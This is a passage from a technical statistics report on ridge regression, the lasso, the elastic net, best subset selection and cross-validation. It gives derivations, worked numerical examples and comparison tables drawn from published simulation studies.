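Every term of the derivative is negative when $\lambda$ is below $\sigma^2/\alpha_{\max}^2$, where $\alpha_{\max}^2$ is the largest of the $\alpha_j^2$, so the total error falls as $\lambda$ rises from zero to that value. Multiplying each term by $d_j^2$ gives the same result for prediction error at the training inputs.

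This is consistent with the much older Gauss-Markov theorem, under which least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator. Bandeira and colleagues prove the theorem by comparing least squares only with other estimators that are right on average. Ridge estimates are biased towards zero, so the theorem does not cover them.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the true coefficients. If size and rooms both have a true coefficient of 1, the outcome depends only on their sum. A penalty of 10 then lowers the total coefficient error from 1.005 to 0.017, and the best penalty is about 12. If the coefficients are 1 and −1, the outcome depends only on the difference, and the same penalty of 10 raises the error to 1.67. The best penalty is now about 0.5, which gives an error of 0.67.

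Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give an equation for the $\lambda$ that minimises prediction error at the training inputs:

$$\lambda=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\alpha_j^2},\qquad w_j=\frac{d_j^4}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^3}.$$

The best penalty is thus the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true coefficients, which generalises the rule for one coefficient. Because the weights depend on $\lambda$, Timmermans and Alvarez solve for it by repeated substitution, which they prove converges when the noise is small enough.

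An analyst could replace the unknown $\alpha_j^2$ with estimates, but Hoerl and Kennard warned that least squares overestimates them and so makes the penalty too small. In the one-coefficient example with a true value of 1, $b^2$ averages 2. The theorem also covers only a $\lambda$ fixed in advance, so it gives no guarantee for a $\lambda$ estimated from the same outcomes.

Hoerl and Kennard conceded that choosing a penalty seems to require some upper bound on the true coefficients. They thought this was a minor obstacle in practice, because real coefficients are never infinite and an engineer usually knows roughly what is plausible. They advised plotting all the coefficients against $\lambda$, in a graph they called the ridge trace, and choosing a value of $\lambda$ at which the coefficients have stabilised, their signs and sizes are sensible, and the training error hasn't grown unreasonably.

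*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) treats the same problem with decision theory. An analyst who wants the lowest worst-case error and sets no limit on the true coefficients should choose $\lambda=0$, because the squared bias from any positive penalty grows without limit as the true coefficients grow, while the error of least squares does not depend on them. Justifying a positive penalty in that framework requires either a bound on the coefficients or a probability distribution for them. Most analysts instead choose $\lambda$ by its performance on held-out data, usually through cross-validation.

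### Ninety predictors again

In the earlier example with $n=100$, $p=90$, independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and noise of variance 1, suppose the true coefficients are all the same size, about 0.105, so that their squares add up to 1. Ignoring the predictors and always predicting zero gives an error of 2 on new data, 1 from the noise and 1 from the missed effects. Least squares does far worse, with an error of 11.

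Each squared coefficient is 1/90, so the one-coefficient rule gives $\lambda=1/(1/90)=90$. In a training set like this one, the $d_j^2$ run from roughly 0.3 to 380. For a combination with $d_j^2=0.3$, the coefficient error is about 3.3 under least squares and averages 0.011 under ridge. At $d_j^2=380$ both errors are below 0.003, so nearly all of the gain comes from the combinations that barely vary.

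Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived the error of ridge on new data for large $n$ and $p$ with a fixed ratio $\gamma=p/n$. Let $\alpha^2$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients. For independent inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the error at the best penalty is

$$R^*=\frac12\left[1-\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\alpha^2+\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\alpha^2\right)^2+4\alpha^2}\;\right].$$

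With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha^2=1$, the fraction $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is 0.111, and

$$R^*=\tfrac12\left[0.889+\sqrt{1.111^2+4}\right]=\tfrac12\,[0.889+2.288]=1.59 .$$

The best penalty in their notation is $\gamma/\alpha^2=0.9$. Their formula for the coefficients multiplies it by $n$, which makes it 90 here. Their companion formula for other penalties gives the remaining rows of this table, except the first and last, which are exact.

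| Penalty $\lambda$ | Effective degrees of freedom | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 90 | 11.00 |
| 1 | 84 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 68 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 54 | 1.72 |
| 90 | 37 | 1.59 |
| 300 | 19 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.85 |
| No limit (always zero) | 0 | 2.00 |

In this example, setting $\lambda$ to a third of its best value or three times it raises the error by only about 0.1, so a rough guess does nearly as well. A small penalty of 1 makes the inversion numerically safe but leaves the error far above that of always predicting zero.

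At the best penalty, ridge has an average training error of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for least squares, but it predicts much better. The large-sample formula is an approximation at $n=100$. For least squares it gives 10, while the exact value is 11. Dobriban and Wager found it accurate for tuned ridge in simulations with as few as 20 training examples.

The average error of ridge would still be 1.59 if one coefficient were 1 and the other 89 were zero, instead of all being spread evenly. Rotating independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance changes neither their distribution nor the penalty, so the average error depends on the coefficients only through $\alpha^2$. The lasso, which can set coefficients exactly to zero, is designed for cases where most of them are zero.

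The formula also applies to the earlier example of ten strong and forty weak predictors, where $\alpha^2=1.3$. Ridge on all fifty, with $\lambda$ near 38, has an error of about 1.47, compared with 2.02 for least squares on all fifty and 1.56 for least squares on the ten strongest. Ridge also doesn't require knowing which ten predictors are strong.

### A Gaussian prior

The ridge solution is also the answer to a Bayesian question. Suppose that, before seeing the data, an analyst believes each coefficient comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, independently of the others. If the noise is Gaussian too, the probability density of the coefficients given the data is proportional to

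$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|y-X\beta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\sum_j\beta_j^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

Multiplying the exponent by $-2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge objective with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The posterior density of the coefficients is Gaussian, so its peak, the ridge solution, is also its mean. In the ninety-predictor example $\tau^2=1/90$, which again gives a penalty of 90.

In this reading, a large $\lambda$ corresponds to a belief that the coefficients are small compared with the noise. Hastie adds that the Gaussian prior suits problems where many predictors each have a small effect. Dobriban and Wager give the example of classifying documents by their word counts, where ridge-type methods work reliably even when there are far more distinct words than documents.

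The prior can be centred on any chosen values $\beta_0$ instead of zero. The solution then has $X^\top y+\lambda\beta_0$ in place of $X^\top y$, which shrinks the coefficients towards $\beta_0$. A hospital could use this to adapt a published risk model to its own patients, by setting $\beta_0$ to the published coefficients and choosing a larger $\lambda$ the more it trusts them.

### Units and the constant term

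Ridge predictions depend on the units of the inputs, unlike least-squares predictions. If an analyst records length in millimetres instead of metres, its coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller and its contribution to the penalty a million times smaller, so ridge hardly shrinks the coefficient.

The usual remedy is to standardise each predictor by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. New cases must be standardised with the same two numbers. Standardising amounts to assuming that a change of one standard deviation is equally likely to matter for every predictor. This is a convention, and someone with better information about the predictors can scale them differently.

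The constant term is not normally penalised. Penalising it would pull predictions towards the zero of whatever scale the outcome is measured on, so a temperature forecast would depend on whether the analyst worked in Celsius or kelvin. Hastie's method for squared error is to subtract the means from the predictors and the outcome, fit ridge without a constant, and add the outcome's mean back to the predictions.

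Scaling also affects whether published values of $\lambda$ can be compared directly. Hoerl and Kennard scaled each predictor to have a sum of squares of 1, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives a sum of squares of about $n$. Their penalties are therefore smaller by a factor of about $n$, as are those of Dobriban and Wager.

### When ridge adds little

Ridge lowers the error mainly by reducing variance, so it has little to offer when least squares has little variance to begin with. Dobriban and Wager's formula shows how the gain depends on the number of predictors and the strength of the signal. With $n=100$ and noise of variance 1, the best penalty gives these errors on new data:

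| Predictors $p$ | Ridge, $\alpha^2=1$ | Ridge, $\alpha^2=10$ | Ridge, $\alpha^2=100$ | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.59 | 3.28 | 6.64 | 10.00 |

The last column uses the large-sample value $1/(1-\gamma)$ so that all columns use the same approximation. With ten predictors, ridge makes almost no difference at any signal strength. With fifty, ridge removes more than half of the avoidable error when the signal is weak and almost none when the signal is strong. With more predictors than examples, the best ridge penalty is zero or negative for some kinds of data.

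Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, found a real case that needed no shrinkage. Their model predicted the lung capacity of 654 children from age, height, sex and smoking, and explained 81% of the variance. A simpler method than ridge regression multiplies all coefficients by one common factor, and they estimated the best factor for this model to be 1.00 (95% interval 0.96–1.04). A model of blood pressure in 262 patients explained only 23% of the variance, and its estimated factor was 0.94 (0.77–1.18). When they cut that data set to 50 patients, the factor fell to 0.78 and the interval widened to 0.43–1.21.

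So the data sets that need the most shrinkage also give the least information about how much to apply. Riley and colleagues confirmed this for ridge and other penalties in simulations of a yes-or-no outcome, with 20 predictors and between 100 and 1,000 people. The penalties improved predictions on average, but in small samples the chosen $\lambda$ varied widely between data sets, and the quality of the predictions varied with it. The researchers advise against treating a penalty as a substitute for enough data.

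Part of the problem is how $\lambda$ is chosen. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* reports simulations very similar to the earlier ones, in which ridge with modified ways of choosing $\lambda$ gave better-calibrated risk predictions than an unpenalised fit. This held near the recommended sample sizes, and prediction error improved only slightly.

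## The lasso: setting some coefficients to zero

Ridge regression keeps every predictor in the model. The lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, and this sets some of them to exactly zero. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed it to combine the stability of ridge regression with the short, readable models that come from selecting a subset of the predictors. The lasso coefficients minimise

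$$\tfrac12\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j| .$$

The factor ½ only simplifies the formulas. Many papers leave it out, and $\lambda$ must then be twice as large to give the same fit. As with ridge, the result depends on the units of the inputs, so from here on each predictor has mean zero and squared training values that sum to 1. The outcome also has mean zero.

### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

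For every $\lambda$ there is a budget $t$ such that minimising the squared error subject to $\sum_j|\beta_j|\le t$ gives the same solution. With two coefficients, the points within this budget form a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. The points of equal squared error form ellipses centred on the least-squares solution. The lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse to reach the square touches it, and this point is often a corner.

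Suppose two uncorrelated predictors with equal variance have least-squares coefficients 3 and 0.8, and the lasso budget is 2. The ellipses are then circles, and the point of the square nearest the least-squares solution is the corner $(2, 0)$. Ridge regression limits the sum of squared coefficients, so its region is a disc, which has no corners. The nearest point of a disc of radius 2 is $(1.93, 0.52)$, so both predictors stay in the model.

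The same result follows from comparing costs. Let $x_j$ be the column of training values for predictor $j$, and let $r=y-X\hat\beta$ be the residuals. Moving a coefficient from zero by a small amount $\delta$, in the better direction, lowers the first term of the objective by about $\delta|x_j^\top r|$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The move pays only if $|x_j^\top r|>\lambda$. The solution therefore satisfies

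$$x_j^\top r=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j\neq0,\qquad |x_j^\top r|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j=0 .$$

Under ridge, the same small move adds only $\lambda\delta^2$ to the penalty, which is negligible next to $\delta|x_j^\top r|$. Any correlation with the residuals, however weak, therefore makes a coefficient nonzero.

### Soft thresholding

If the predictors are uncorrelated, $x_j^\top r$ is the least-squares coefficient $b_j$ minus $\hat\beta_j$, and the condition above gives each coefficient directly:

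$$\hat\beta_j=S(b_j,\lambda)=\mathrm{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

This operation, called soft thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero. Ridge divides every coefficient by $1+\lambda$, while best subset selection keeps the largest coefficients unchanged and drops the others. With $\lambda=1$ for both penalties:

| Least squares | Lasso | Ridge | Best subset of two |
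|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The equal value of $\lambda$ does not make the two penalties equally strong, but their errors have different shapes. For a single coefficient with noise variance 1 and $\lambda=1$, the mean squared errors are:

| True value | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
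| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.50 | 2.00 |

The lasso does better than ridge when the true coefficient is zero or large, and worse in between. Its bias never exceeds $\lambda$, whereas ridge's bias grows in proportion to the true coefficient.

Tibshirani also gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which the lasso solution is the peak of the posterior density when each coefficient has a double-exponential prior. This prior puts more probability near zero and in the tails than the Gaussian prior that corresponds to ridge regression. The peak can have coefficients of exactly zero, but the posterior mean generally does not.

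### Coordinate descent

With correlated predictors there is no such direct formula. If we hold all the coefficients but one fixed, though, the remaining problem has a single predictor, and soft thresholding solves it. Coordinate descent repeats this for each coefficient in turn:

1. Start with all coefficients at zero.
2. For predictor $j$, compute the partial residual, which is the outcome minus the contributions of all the other predictors: $r^{(j)}=y-\sum_{k\ne j}x_k\beta_k$.
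3. Compute $w_j=x_j^\top r^{(j)}$, the least-squares coefficient of the partial residual on predictor $j$.
4. Set $\beta_j=S(w_j,\lambda)$.
5. Go on to the next predictor, and cycle through all of them until the coefficients stop changing.

Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.5, with $x_1^\top y=3$, $x_2^\top y=2.5$ and $\lambda=1$. The first step sets $\beta_1=S(3,1)=2$. Then $w_2=2.5-0.5\times2=1.5$, so $\beta_2=0.5$. The second cycle gives 1.75 and 0.625, the third gives 1.69 and 0.66, and the values settle at 1.67 and 0.67. No step can raise the objective. Because the objective is convex and its penalty is a separate term for each coefficient, a point that cannot be improved by changing one coefficient at a time is a minimum.

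Analysts need solutions for many values of the penalty $\lambda$ to choose among them on held-out data. Software usually starts at the smallest $\lambda$ that sets every coefficient to zero, the largest $|x_j^\top y|$, and works downwards, starting each fit from the previous solution. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, report that for 500 examples and 100 predictors this method computes solutions for 100 penalties in less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

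### Prediction error when few predictors matter

If only $s$ of the $p$ predictors affect the outcome, the lasso can have an average squared prediction error of order $\sigma^2 s\log p/n$, not counting the noise in the new outcome. Least squares on all the predictors has an error of $\sigma^2p/n$ at the training inputs, and least squares on the right $s$ predictors would have an error of $\sigma^2s/n$. The lasso's extra factor of $\log p$ comes from not knowing in advance which predictors matter.

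It comes from the largest of many noisy coefficients. Even if all $p$ true coefficients were zero, the largest of $p$ uncorrelated least-squares estimates would be around $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p}$. A threshold at that level removes nearly all the noise from the useless predictors. It also moves each of the $s$ useful coefficients by the same amount, which adds a squared bias of $2\sigma^2\log p$ apiece. Tibshirani quotes a bound of this kind that Donoho and Johnstone proved in 1994 for uncorrelated predictors. With such a threshold, the total squared coefficient error is on average at most

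$$(2\log p+1)\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\min(\beta_j^2,\sigma^2)\Big)\le(2\log p+1)(s+1)\,\sigma^2 .$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the prediction error at the training inputs. For $n=2{,}000$, $p=1{,}000$ and $s=5$, the bound is $0.044\sigma^2$, compared with $0.5\sigma^2$ for least squares on all 1,000 variables and $0.0025\sigma^2$ for least squares on the five relevant ones.

With correlated predictors, the rate holds only under further conditions. The penalty must exceed the largest correlation that noise alone produces, so its size depends on $\sigma$, and the noise must not have too many extreme values. The predictors must also satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires any combination that puts most of its weight on a few predictors to vary appreciably in the training set. If $p>n$, some combinations do not vary at all, but they may be harmless if they spread their weight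 over many predictors. Without this condition, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log p/n}$.

### Finding the right predictors

The lasso often selects the wrong predictors, though it can still predict well. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed that what they call the irrepresentable condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select exactly the right predictors, with the right signs, as the amount of data grows.

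The condition follows from the costs above. Suppose a lasso fit includes only the relevant predictors, with the right signs. Each of them then has $x_k^\top r=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_k)$. Now regress an irrelevant predictor $x_j$ on the relevant ones and call the coefficients $a_{jk}$. Apart from a small random part, its own product with the residuals is $\lambda\sum_k a_{jk}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_k)$. The irrelevant predictor stays out only if this is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value, so the condition is

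$$\Big|\sum_{k\ \text{relevant}}a_{jk}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_k)\Big|<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant }j .$$

Zhao and Yu give an example with 1,000 cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the outcome and the irrelevant third predictor is $x_3=\frac23x_1+\frac23x_2+\frac13e$, where $e$ is independent noise. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the sum is $\frac43$ and the condition fails. A coefficient of 1 on $x_3$ gives similar predictions to coefficients of $\frac23$ on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but its penalty is 1 instead of $\frac43$. As $\lambda$ falls, $x_3$ enters the model first and stays in. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the two terms in the sum cancel, and a suitable $\lambda$ gives the right model.

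The condition holds for some common patterns, such as correlations that decay as a power of the distance between predictors. It also holds whenever all correlations are below $1/(2s-1)$, which is 0.11 with five relevant predictors ($s = 5$). Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices to see how often it holds more generally. With 32 predictors, it held in 83% of draws when four were relevant, 22% when eight were and 1.3% when sixteen were. With 256 predictors and 64 relevant ones, it held in none of 1,000 draws. These figures are not estimates for real data, because the random matrices include many strong correlations. An analyst can't check the condition on real data without knowing which predictors are relevant.

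Even when the condition holds, a penalty chosen for prediction usually selects too many predictors. Tibshirani simulated data sets of 20 examples with eight predictors, of which three mattered, and with correlations that decayed in the way the condition allows. The lasso selected exactly the right three in 2.5% of data sets, but its selection included all three in 95.5%. Best subset selection chose exactly the right three in 24% of data sets, but included all three in only 53.5%. The lasso tends to keep extra predictors because the same $\lambda$ controls selection and shrinkage. A penalty large enough to remove the last useless predictors also shrinks the coefficients of the useful ones too much.

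### Correlated predictors and the elastic net

If two predictors are identical, the lasso has no unique solution. Suppose both have $x^\top y=3$ and $\lambda=1$. The two coefficients must add up to 2, but $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ give the same predictions and the same penalty. When two predictors are nearly identical, the solution is usually unique, but a small change in the data can change which one the lasso selects. Biologists face this problem when looking for genes related to a disease, because genes in the same biological pathway tend to be active together. The lasso also selects at most $n$ predictors when $p>n$, and gene studies often have thousands of genes and fewer than a hundred patients.

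Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding a ridge penalty to the lasso:

$$\tfrac12\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

The squares make an equal split the cheapest one. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the two identical predictors above get a coefficient of 0.67 each. For predictors with correlation $\rho$ and coefficients of the same sign, Zou and Hastie proved that

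$$|\hat\beta_i-\hat\beta_j|\le\frac{\|y\|}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

so strongly correlated predictors get similar coefficients and tend to enter or leave the model together. Coordinate descent needs only one change, which is to divide the soft-thresholded value by $1+\lambda_2$. Because the two penalties together shrink the coefficients too much, Zou and Hastie multiply the final coefficients by $1+\lambda_2$. In the example, this turns 0.67 into 1.33.

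Zou and Hastie compared the methods on simulated data with 50 training examples and 40 predictors. Fifteen predictors affected the outcome and 25 did not. The 15 relevant predictors formed three groups of five near-copies. The median squared error was 34.5 for the elastic net, 46.6 for the lasso and 64.5 for ridge. The elastic net typically kept 16 predictors and the lasso 11. This design suits the elastic net, but the elastic net's median error was also 13% to 18% lower than the lasso's in three settings modelled on Tibshirani's. In two of those three, ridge predicted better than both.

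Zou and Hastie also used the elastic net to tell two types of leukaemia apart from the activity of 7,129 genes. Using data from 38 training patients, it selected 45 genes, more than the lasso could have selected, and it classified all 34 test patients correctly. Four other methods made between one and four mistakes, but 34 patients are too few to rank the methods on differences this small.

### Few large effects or many small ones

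In the example with ninety predictors, the squared true coefficients add up to 1. The ridge error is 1.59 however that total is divided among the coefficients, but the lasso error depends on the split. If one coefficient is 1 and the other 89 are zero, a standard large-sample approximation gives the lasso an error of about 1.1 at its best penalty. If all ninety are equal, the lasso error is about 1.9, close to the error of 2 from ignoring the predictors.

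Tibshirani's simulations show the same pattern. The table gives the median squared error of the predictions, leaving out the noise in new outcomes. The first three rows are from simulations with 20 examples and eight predictors, and the last is from one with 100 examples and 40 predictors.

| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5, the rest zero | 2.89 | 3.53 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
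| 3, 1.5 and 2, the rest zero | 2.79 | 3.21 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| All eight 0.85 | 6.50 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 9.05 |
| Twenty of 2, twenty zero | 137.3 | 57.4 | 64.9 | not run |

Best subset selection did best with one large effect and worst with eight small ones, where ridge was far ahead. Ridge was also slightly ahead in the last row, even though half the coefficients there were zero. Each effect there was small compared with the noise, which had a standard deviation of 15, and every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5.

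The second row is less clear. Tibshirani describes the noise as having a standard deviation of 3, as in the third row, but the least-squares error matches a standard deviation of 2. He also ranks ridge above subset selection for a moderate number of moderate effects, whereas in the table ridge did worse than least squares. Some positive ridge penalty always improves on least squares on average, so ridge probably did worse here because the penalty was chosen with only 20 examples.

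### Subset selection at different noise levels

Best subset selection was long impractical beyond about 30 or 40 predictors, because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added predictor. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used modern optimisation software to solve much larger problems, and in their simulations it usually predicted better than the lasso. Hastie and colleagues repeated the comparison with more noise.

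Hastie and colleagues measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true function divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Even a perfect model explains only half the variance in the outcome at a ratio of 1, and 86% at a ratio of 6. The 2016 simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10, which Hastie and colleagues consider unrealistic for most noisy observational data, where explaining 20% of the variance may be typical. They tested ratios from 0.05 to 6 and chose the penalty or subset size for each method on a separate validation set.

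With 100 examples and ten predictors, five of them relevant, the lasso predicted better than best subset selection at signal-to-noise ratios below about 1.22 and worse above that. With 500 examples and 100 predictors, again with five relevant, the crossover was at about 0.42, where a perfect model explains 30% of the variance. With 1,000 predictors and only 50 or 100 examples, best subset selection often did not predict better than the lasso at any ratio tested.

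These results fit the earlier tables. Best subset selection leaves the chosen coefficients unshrunk, which helps when the relevant predictors stand out clearly from the noise. When they don't, the search fits noise. The lasso also searches, but its shrinkage offsets the overfitting that the search adds, and at a fixed $\lambda$ its effective degrees of freedom equal the expected number of predictors it selects.

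Hastie and colleagues stopped the optimiser after three minutes per subset size, so best subset selection might have done better with more computing time. With 1,000 predictors, the optimiser confirmed the best subset for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average. Forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time, predicted about as well as best subset selection and took less than a second. With 100 predictors, a full set of solutions took about two hours for best subset selection and 0.009 seconds for the lasso.

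The best method overall was a version of the relaxed lasso, which did at least as well as every other method in nearly all settings. It averages the lasso coefficients with the least-squares coefficients on the predictors that the lasso selected. In the soft-thresholding example, equal weights turn the lasso's 2 and −1 into 2.5 and −1.5 and leave the zeros unchanged. The validation data determine the weights, so the shrinkage can be heavy when noise is high and light when it is low. The differences in the share of variance explained were small, though, and Hastie and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to favour methods that are easy to compute.

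### Economic data

Simulations can show which method suits which kinds of coefficients, but not which kinds are common in practice. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) studied that question using six well-known economic data sets in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*. Their Bayesian model gives each coefficient some probability of being nonzero and draws the nonzero ones from a Gaussian distribution. It estimates both that probability and the amount of shrinkage from the data, so the fitted model can use a few predictors, keep all of them with ridge-like shrinkage, or fall anywhere in between.

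Only the data set on murder rates in 48 US states, with 284 possible control variables, clearly favoured a short list of predictors. For economic growth in 90 countries and for court rulings on government seizures of private property, the data favoured including all the predictors. For monthly US industrial production, the best models used about 30 of 130 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30. Many different sets did about equally well, partly because the predictors carry similar information. The study's subtitle calls this "the illusion of sparsity".

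Giannone and colleagues then tested predictions on data left out of the fitting. Except when predicting murder rates, models limited to five or ten predictors generally did worse than an average over many models of different sizes. Single models chosen by the lasso and similar methods beat that average in only a few cases, and then only slightly. In simulations with 200 examples, the lasso selected far too few predictors when all 100 mattered. The simulations used a penalty from a theoretical formula that assumes few predictors matter, so a penalty chosen on held-out data might have kept more.

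Their model can err in the other direction. If a few relevant predictors are closely correlated with many irrelevant ones, it may favour a long list of predictors when only a few matter. The length of the list also depends on how analysts define the predictors. If the outcome depends only on the average of 100 indicators, an analyst who computes the average first needs one predictor, while one who uses the original indicators needs all 100.

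## Cross-validation: estimating error on new data and choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose the penalty for ridge or the lasso with held-out data, but with only 50 or 100 examples, holding some out leaves too few to fit the model and too few to measure its error. Cross-validation avoids this by using every example for both purposes, but never measures a model's error on examples used to fit it.

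### k-fold cross-validation

To choose $\lambda$ this way, an analyst works through these steps:

1. List the candidate values of $\lambda$, often about 100 of them, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. Split the $n$ examples at random into $k$ equal parts, called folds. Common choices are $k=5$ and $k=10$.
3. Set one fold aside. Fit the model to the other $k-1$ folds, once for each $\lambda$, and record the loss of each fit on the fold set aside.
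4. Repeat step 3 for every other fold, which gives one held-out loss per example for each $\lambda$.
5. Average these $n$ losses for each $\lambda$. The average is the cross-validation error.
6. Take the $\lambda$ with the lowest cross-validation error and refit the model to all $n$ examples.

Suppose six examples are split into three folds. The only input $x$ is always 1 or −1, and the model is $\hat y=\beta x$ with no constant term, so the ridge slope is $\sum xy/(\sum x^2+\lambda)$. The pairs $(x,y)$ are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,1)$ in fold 1, $(1,3)$ and $(-1,0)$ in fold 2, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ in fold 3. With fold 1 set aside, $\sum xy=3$ and $\sum x^2=4$, so the slope is 0.75 at $\lambda=0$ and 0.375 at $\lambda=4$. With the slope of 0.375, the predictions for fold 1 are off by 1.625 and 1.375, a mean squared error of 2.27.

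| $\lambda$ | Error on fold 1 | Error on fold 2 | Error on fold 3 | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 3.81 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 4.14 | 1.25 | 2.55 |
| 12 | 2.35 | 4.32 | 1.06 | 2.58 |
| No limit (slope zero) | 2.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

The lowest error is at $\lambda=4$. Refitting to all six examples with that penalty gives a slope of $4/(6+4)=0.4$, compared with 0.67 for least squares.

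The penalty causes all of the shrinkage. Cross-validation only measures error, and the same steps can compare polynomials of different degrees or nearest-neighbour models with different numbers of neighbours. If $\lambda=0$ were the only candidate, the final model would be ordinary least squares, and cross-validation would give a better estimate of its error without reducing any overfitting.

In the table, the errors differ much more between folds than between penalties. The one-standard-error rule allows for this by picking the largest $\lambda$ whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error is the standard deviation of the $k$ fold errors at the best $\lambda$, divided by $\sqrt k$. Here the best $\lambda$ is 4, where the fold errors have a standard deviation of 1.47 and a standard error of 0.85. Every penalty with an error up to 3.40 qualifies,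 so the rule picks one large enough to drop the predictor altogether.

The rule is most useful with the lasso, where a larger penalty usually leaves fewer useless predictors in the model. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), cross-validation picks the better model in large enough samples if the candidates are well separated. When candidates are nearly tied, a more formal approach than the rule is to keep several models, and the paper constructs a set that includes the best ones with a chosen level of confidence.

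### Leave-one-out with a single fit

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets $k=n$, so each fold is one example. This normally takes $n$ fits for each $\lambda$, but ridge and least squares need only one. The fitted values are $\hat y=H_\lambda y$ with $H_\lambda=X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H_\lambda$ and $\hat y_{(i)}$ the prediction for example $i$ from a fit that excludes it.

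Now put example $i$ back, but with the invented outcome $\hat y_{(i)}$. The coefficients fitted without it already predict this outcome exactly, so they still minimise the objective and do not change. The fitted value at example $i$ is therefore $\hat y_{(i)}$, and since only one outcome differs from the real data,

$$\hat y_{(i)}=\hat y_i-h_i\,(y_i-\hat y_{(i)}),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y_i-\hat y_{(i)}=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_i}.$$

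Dividing each training error by $1-h_i$ gives the leave-one-out error. The $h_i$ add up to the effective degrees of freedom, so the correction is larger for models that follow their training outcomes more closely. An unpenalised constant term adds $1/n$ to each $h_i$ if the predictors have mean zero.

With the six examples and $\lambda=4$, every $h_i$ is $1/10$ and the leave-one-out error is 2.83. The error is 3.20 at $\lambda=0$ and 2.67 with the slope at zero, so choosing by leave-one-out would mean dropping the predictor, whereas choosing by three-fold cross-validation meant keeping it. Six examples are too few to tell whether the predictor should be kept.

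For the ten points from the start of the report, the straight line has a training error of 0.55 and a leave-one-out error of 0.84. A polynomial of degree eight has a training error of 0.16 but a leave-one-out error of about 15,900. Nearly all of the leave-one-out error comes from the two end points, where a polynomial fitted to the other nine points misses by 280.

The lasso has no exact shortcut of this kind, because dropping an example can change which predictors it selects. For logistic regression, the shortcut is approximate. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) compares error intervals from one fit with intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. The single-fit intervals took about a fifth of the computing time but were wider, with median widths of 0.191 against 0.173 on samples of 100 cases, and 0.122 against 0.115 on samples of 200.

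### How many folds

Each fit in $k$-fold cross-validation uses only $n(k-1)/k$ examples, so the estimate describes a model trained on fewer examples than the final one and is usually too high. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the formula $1+p/(m-p-1)$ gives the expected error after training on $m$ examples. With $n=100$ and noise of variance 1:

| Folds | Examples per fit | Average estimate, 10 predictors | Average estimate, 50 predictors |
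|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.26 | infinite |
| 5 | 80 | 1.14 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.13 | 2.28 |
| 20 | 95 | 1.12 | 2.14 |
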